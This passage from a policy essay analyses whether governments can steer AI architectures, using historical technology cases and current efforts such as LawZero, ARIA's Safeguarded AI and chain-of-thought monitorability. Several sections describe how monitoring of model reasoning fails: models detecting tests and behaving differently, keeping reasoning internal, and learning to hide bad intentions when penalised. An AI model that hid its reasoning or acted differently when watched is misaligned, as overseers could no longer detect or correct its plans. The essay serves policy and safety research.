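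The word "lottery" overstates the role of chance. Adding processors is cheaper than making a single one much faster, so a method that can use many processors at once has a real advantage. Suitable hardware is also not enough. ICOT built parallel machines especially for logic programming, and logic programming still lost. As early as 1987, researchers were running neural networks on the Connection Machine, a parallel computer that DARPA had supported. But such machines cost millions of dollars, while a good gaming graphics card cost about $500 in 2012. Hardware therefore explains when neural networks overtook symbolic AI better than it explains why.

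The argument is more convincing when the rivals are both neural networks. Recurrent networks, which were standard for language until about 2017, process a text one word at a time, and each step depends on the one before. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, can process all the words of a training text at once. Its inventors at Google presented this as one of its main advantages. The two designs might have compared quite differently on a machine that was fast at long chains of small steps.

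Funders had some influence even on graphics chips, which were built for games. CUDA grew out of Brook, a programming language that Ian Buck developed at Stanford, with support from DARPA and others, before he joined Nvidia. Brook was meant to make graphics chips useful for scientific calculation in general, not for neural networks specifically.

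## What the cases imply for steering AI architectures

The table below compares the main cases. The answers in the fifth column are judgements, because nobody can rerun history without the steering.

| Case | Lever | Favoured design | Did it win? | Would it have won anyway? | Was the aim served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy reactors | First purchases | Light water | Yes | Perhaps in America, probably not in France or Britain | Submarines yes, cheap civilian power no |
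| German solar tariff | Demand subsidy | Solar power, any cell | Solar became cheap, and silicon took the market | Silicon probably, cheap solar only years later | Clean power yes, lasting industry no |
| California's car quotas | Mandate | In effect, battery cars | Over fuel cells yes, over petrol not yet | Over fuel cells, probably | Late and in part |
| China's battery subsidy | Conditional subsidy | Nickel-based batteries | For a few years | No | Longer range, yes |
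| GSM | Standard | One digital phone system | Yes, for a generation | Unclear | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Ban | Anything but CFCs | Yes | No | Ozone yes, climate not at first |
| American lamp law | Performance standard | Any efficient lamp | Yes, mainly LEDs | Mostly | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | Single-design programme | Logic programming | No | No | Training yes, new computers no |
| Clinch River | Single-design programme | Sodium-cooled breeder | No | No | No |
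| DARPA speech tests | Shared tests | None named; statistical methods gained | Yes | Probably, some years later | Yes |
| Canadian neural network programme | Small research grant | Neural networks | Yes | Probably, a few years later | Yes |

Steering more often changed when a technology won than which technology won. Silicon cells, LEDs, statistical speech recognition and neural networks would probably all have won eventually without it. The clearest exceptions are CFCs, which refrigerator makers would have kept using, and light-water reactors in Europe, where France and Britain had their own reactor designs.

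The cases suggest five conditions that help steering succeed:

- **Early action.** The Navy chose light water before a civilian market existed, when a few orders could still make a difference.
- **A funder who is big relative to the market.** Germany installed about 45% of the world's new solar capacity in 2010.
- **A substitute that already works.** Lithium-ion batteries were powering laptops long before carmakers bought them in bulk. California ordered electric cars in 1990, before anyone could make a good enough battery.
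- **A goal that people can measure.** DARPA counted wrong words, and Congress set a minimum amount of light per watt. The Fifth Generation project had a speed target, but the speed said little about whether the machines were useful.
- **Support that lasts.** Germany guaranteed its solar tariff for 20 years. Nickel-based batteries lost their lead in China soon after the extra payment for them shrank.

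These are only hypotheses, since the cases are few and the famous ones are not typical. None of the conditions is enough alone. Japan acted early and funded logic programming steadily for a decade, but it still lost.

### Three current attempts

Scientist AI, the system without goals of its own that Bengio and colleagues proposed, is the best-funded attempt to build a safer kind of AI. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough money for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny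 projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

Scientist AI is still in development, so it is not yet a working substitute. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and its managers told Patriquin (*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026) that they would first build a guardrail for other companies' models and might later offer a complete rival. That order makes sense because a guardrail would give LawZero customers and experience before it has to compete with anyone.

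The British research agency ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and has given it £59 million. ARIA described the original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents. In November 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI for this purpose. He explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities "by default". ARIA also dropped a planned round of industrial applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

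Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to software for writing and checking proofs, and that it no longer relies on timely international agreement about gatekeepers. It now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. ARIA avoided the mistake of Clinch River's supporters, who kept funding the project after the case for it had collapsed. But ARIA has largely given up on changing how companies deploy AI, and its tools will mostly help people use the incumbent models more safely.

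In the third attempt, which has no budget, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations asked AI developers in July 2025 to protect the readable "chain of thought" of current models, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A second program can read this text and flag, for example, a plan to cheat.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why readability depends on architecture. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. To reason for longer than one pass allows, it has to write something down and read it back, so the text serves as its working memory. An architecture that can repeat its internal calculations has less need to write. Nobody designed transformers to be readable, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes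 their readability to "good fortune rather than inevitability". The 2025 paper asked developers to measure readability, publish the results and consider them before adopting a new architecture.

Fourteen months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) identifies the reported technique as "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its calculations through the same layers several times. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this.

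OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the appeal (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). At Astra's launch he said OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling" until it regained confidence (TechRadar, *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*). The appeal had some effect, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all report difficulties in monitoring their newest models. But Davies and Bearman (2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*) conclude from Astra's release that the threat to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve the feature.

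### Public budgets and private spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about $83 million an hour. The table compares this spending with four public budgets, assuming a pound is worth $1.33 and a Canadian dollar $0.72.

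| Public money | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 1 hour |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million | 2.6 hours |
| British scheme to buy from AI start-ups | £180 million | 2.9 hours |
| Britain's AI security package of October 2026 | £600 million | 10 hours |

The comparison is rough. Much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that could run any architecture, and some of it has nothing to do with AI research. On the other hand, the companies spend their money in one year, while the public programmes spread theirs over several.

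Even so, no government is close to having the influence over AI that Germany had over solar power. Paying for 45% of these four companies' planned spending would cost about $326 billion a year. Public money is more likely to work as Canada's small grant for neural networks did, by sustaining research on a competing design until someone else makes it dominant.

A government can also be a first customer. In December 2026 Britain awarded the first two contracts from its £180 million scheme, worth £3.1 million and £2 million, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Neither contract favours a safer architecture, but the larger one will let the Ministry of Defence change AI suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, so it could adopt a rival more cheaply later.

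A safer architecture would benefit most from customers who need it urgently, as the Navy needed an engine that worked without air. Patriquin reports that large insurers are reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. If they began to insure some architectures and not others, hospitals and power companies might pay extra for the insurable ones, which would give a challenger a niche market, as satellites did for solar cells.

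### What buyers can see

Anyone comparing two AI models can look up their prices and try both on a real task. An afternoon of testing may show which one writes better code, but it reveals very little about safety, because the most serious failures are rare.

If a model has a probability p of failing dangerously on each task, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. Korbak and colleagues warn that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and that this can affect their behaviour.

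Even if buyers could see how safe an AI system is, they would have limited reason to pay for that safety because, as with pollution, many of the people an accident would harm are not customers.

Researchers can measure some safety-related properties. *Think Fast* (2026) tested how much 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, could do without writing down any reasoning. The length of tasks that the best models could complete this way with a 50% success rate doubled about every 373 days. This matters because a monitor that reads the chain of thought can't catch reasoning that never appears there.

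Davies and Bearman want developers to report regularly on five matters:

- whether qualified outsiders can inspect the model's reasoning and details of its architecture;
- how easily people can read the reasoning;
- how accurately it reflects what the model computed;
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses;
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

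They found that none of the three leading developers reports on all five, although at least one developer reports on each. The companies mostly use their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. Speech recognition had the same problem until DARPA introduced shared tests. A shared test of monitorability would probably cost far less than building a new kind of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, might be able to run one. The government plans to give it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

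### How AI differs from power stations

A new reactor design needs mostly new fuel, components and licences, but an AI developer that changes architectures can keep its data centre, much of its training data and most of its staff. This helps explain how the transformer displaced recurrent networks in language processing within a few years of its publication in 2017, without a subsidy or a mandate.

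Lock-in is stronger in the training methods and hardware that recurrent networks and transformers share than in the architectures themselves. An architecture that replaced neural networks would have to do without most of the advantages of these methods and hardware. Scientist AI has an easier path because it would keep those advantages.

It is therefore probably too late to steer AI away from neural networks, but not too late to influence which kind wins. The choice between models that write out their reasoning and models that keep most of it internal appears open now. If Astra does use recurrent depth and sells well, competitors will have a strong reason to copy it, so the best time to act may not last long.

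Quick changes in AI architecture also make the results of steering less likely to last. A country that has built light-water reactors will run them for decades, but a safer AI architecture that became dominant in 2028 could lose to a cheaper one by 2031. One successful push might not be enough, and governments would need a rule or test that applied to each new design.

AI also has increasing returns that power stations lack. A company can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so the leader can serve new customers as soon as it has enough computers. But only a few companies train the most capable models, which should make agreement easier.

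### What it might cost a safer architecture to catch up

The learning curve formula gives a rough idea of what it would cost to make a safer architecture competitive. This example is hypothetical, and all of its numbers are assumptions:

- The safer architecture performs as well as the incumbent but needs twice as much computing, so it costs $2 to do work that costs $1 on the incumbent. Call this amount of work one unit.
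- Buyers will not pay extra for safety, so someone has to cover the difference.
- The challenger has done 1 billion units of work so far. With support, its cumulative total quadruples every year.
- Each time either architecture doubles its cumulative work, the computing it needs per unit falls by 20%, about the rate for lithium-ion cells. A second calculation uses 10%. Nobody knows the true rate for an AI architecture.
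- The price of computing stays the same, and neither architecture benefits from the other's experience.

The result depends heavily on whether the incumbent keeps improving:

| Reduction per doubling | Incumbent | Years to catch up | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stops improving | 1.6 | $2.1 billion |
| 10% | Stops improving | 3.3 | $15.8 billion |
| 20% | Doubles its cumulative work every year | 3.1 | $8.7 billion |
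| 10% | Doubles its cumulative work every year | 6.6 | About $440 billion |

In the third row, the challenger doubles its experience twice a year, so its cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the previous year's. The incumbent's cost falls to 80%. The ratio of the challenger's cost to the incumbent's therefore falls by a fifth each year. It starts at 2 and reaches 1 after 3.1 years. The extra cost is the difference in cost per unit, added up over all the work the challenger does in that time.

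A subsidy of $8.7 billion is about 40 times LawZero's new funding, but only 1.2% of what the four companies plan to spend this year. A group of rich countries could afford it. Finding enough work for the challenger might be harder, because it would have to do about 73 billion units, at a total computing cost of about $52 billion. In the last row, the challenger would have to expand its cumulative work about 9,000-fold, so subsidies alone are not a realistic option.

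Some of the assumptions are probably too pessimistic. If the two architectures could share most improvements, the incumbent's progress would also help the challenger, and the cost would be closer to those in the first two rows. Customers willing to pay double for safety would reduce the subsidy further. The cost is also proportional to the challenger's starting experience. If the challenger needed twice the computing after only 100 million units, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large.

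The most optimistic assumption is that experience can remove the safer design's disadvantage. If that design needs twice the computing because it checks every answer with a second calculation, it may always need more computing than its rival. A temporary subsidy would then not be enough, and governments would have to require the check or pay for it permanently.

### Whether profitable designs win regardless

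Some people think steering is pointless because the most profitable design will win whatever governments do. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay by the start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate work, claims that the future course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic pressures. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley along the easiest path.

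The history of AI gives this view some support, since neural networks would probably have won without the Canadian grant, and logic programming and expert systems failed despite large budgets. Astra also fits, because OpenAI released a more capable but less readable model even though its chief scientist had signed the appeal.

The inevitability argument is much stronger for broad capabilities than for particular designs. Somebody was probably going to build nuclear power stations, but nothing in physics required France to build pressurised-water reactors instead of its own gas-cooled ones. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says that household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because of the electricity industry's influence over consumers, not because electricity was bound to win. For AI safety, the choice of design may matter a great deal even if powerful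 AI of some kind is inevitable.

Rules also affect what is profitable. The ban on CFCs, for example, created a market for substitutes. Determinists could reply that CFCs were a small part of the economy and AI is not, and that a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. This is a serious difficulty, and any agreement on AI architectures would probably need to restrict trade with countries that don't join, as the Montreal Protocol did.

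Steering can also help by making a better design win sooner. Cheap solar power might have arrived eventually without subsidies, but a delay of ten or twenty years would have meant burning a lot more coal. Similarly, a safer AI architecture that would win only in the long run might arrive too late to prevent some accidents.

### Choosing a design that is no safer

A government could also make its favoured design dominant and then discover that the design is no safer than the alternatives. CFCs are a warning, because manufacturers originally adopted them as the safe choice.

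The current proposals for AI could fail in similar ways. Scientist AI would have no goals, but someone could use its accurate predictions to choose the actions that best serve a harmful goal. A user could also put it in a loop with a program that carries out its suggestions, and the combination would behave much like an agent. Bengio's team may be able to prevent this, but nobody can test the safeguards at full scale until a full-scale system exists.

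Even when a model's reasoning is readable, it can write something harmless while the reasoning that matters stays internal, so Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety. They also think firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways.

Measuring a property can also damage it. Davies and Bearman note that when developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them instead of changing its behaviour. Unlike a lamp being tested for efficiency, an AI model can change how it behaves in response to being measured. A rule that required clean-looking reasoning might therefore make the reasoning less informative.

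Experts can also change their minds. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple used to call himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". He has since become more interested in an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Whether or not he is right, a government that had written his earlier views into law would now find them hard to remove.

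These risks are a reason to use policies that are easy to reverse while the evidence is weak. Governments can fund several designs, pay for independent tests and require developers to give inspectors access. A government that funds a guardrail that doesn't work loses the grant money, but one that bans every rival to an unproven architecture may also never learn that one of them was safer. New options are still appearing. For example, *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes keeping AI monitorable by dividing it into compartments.
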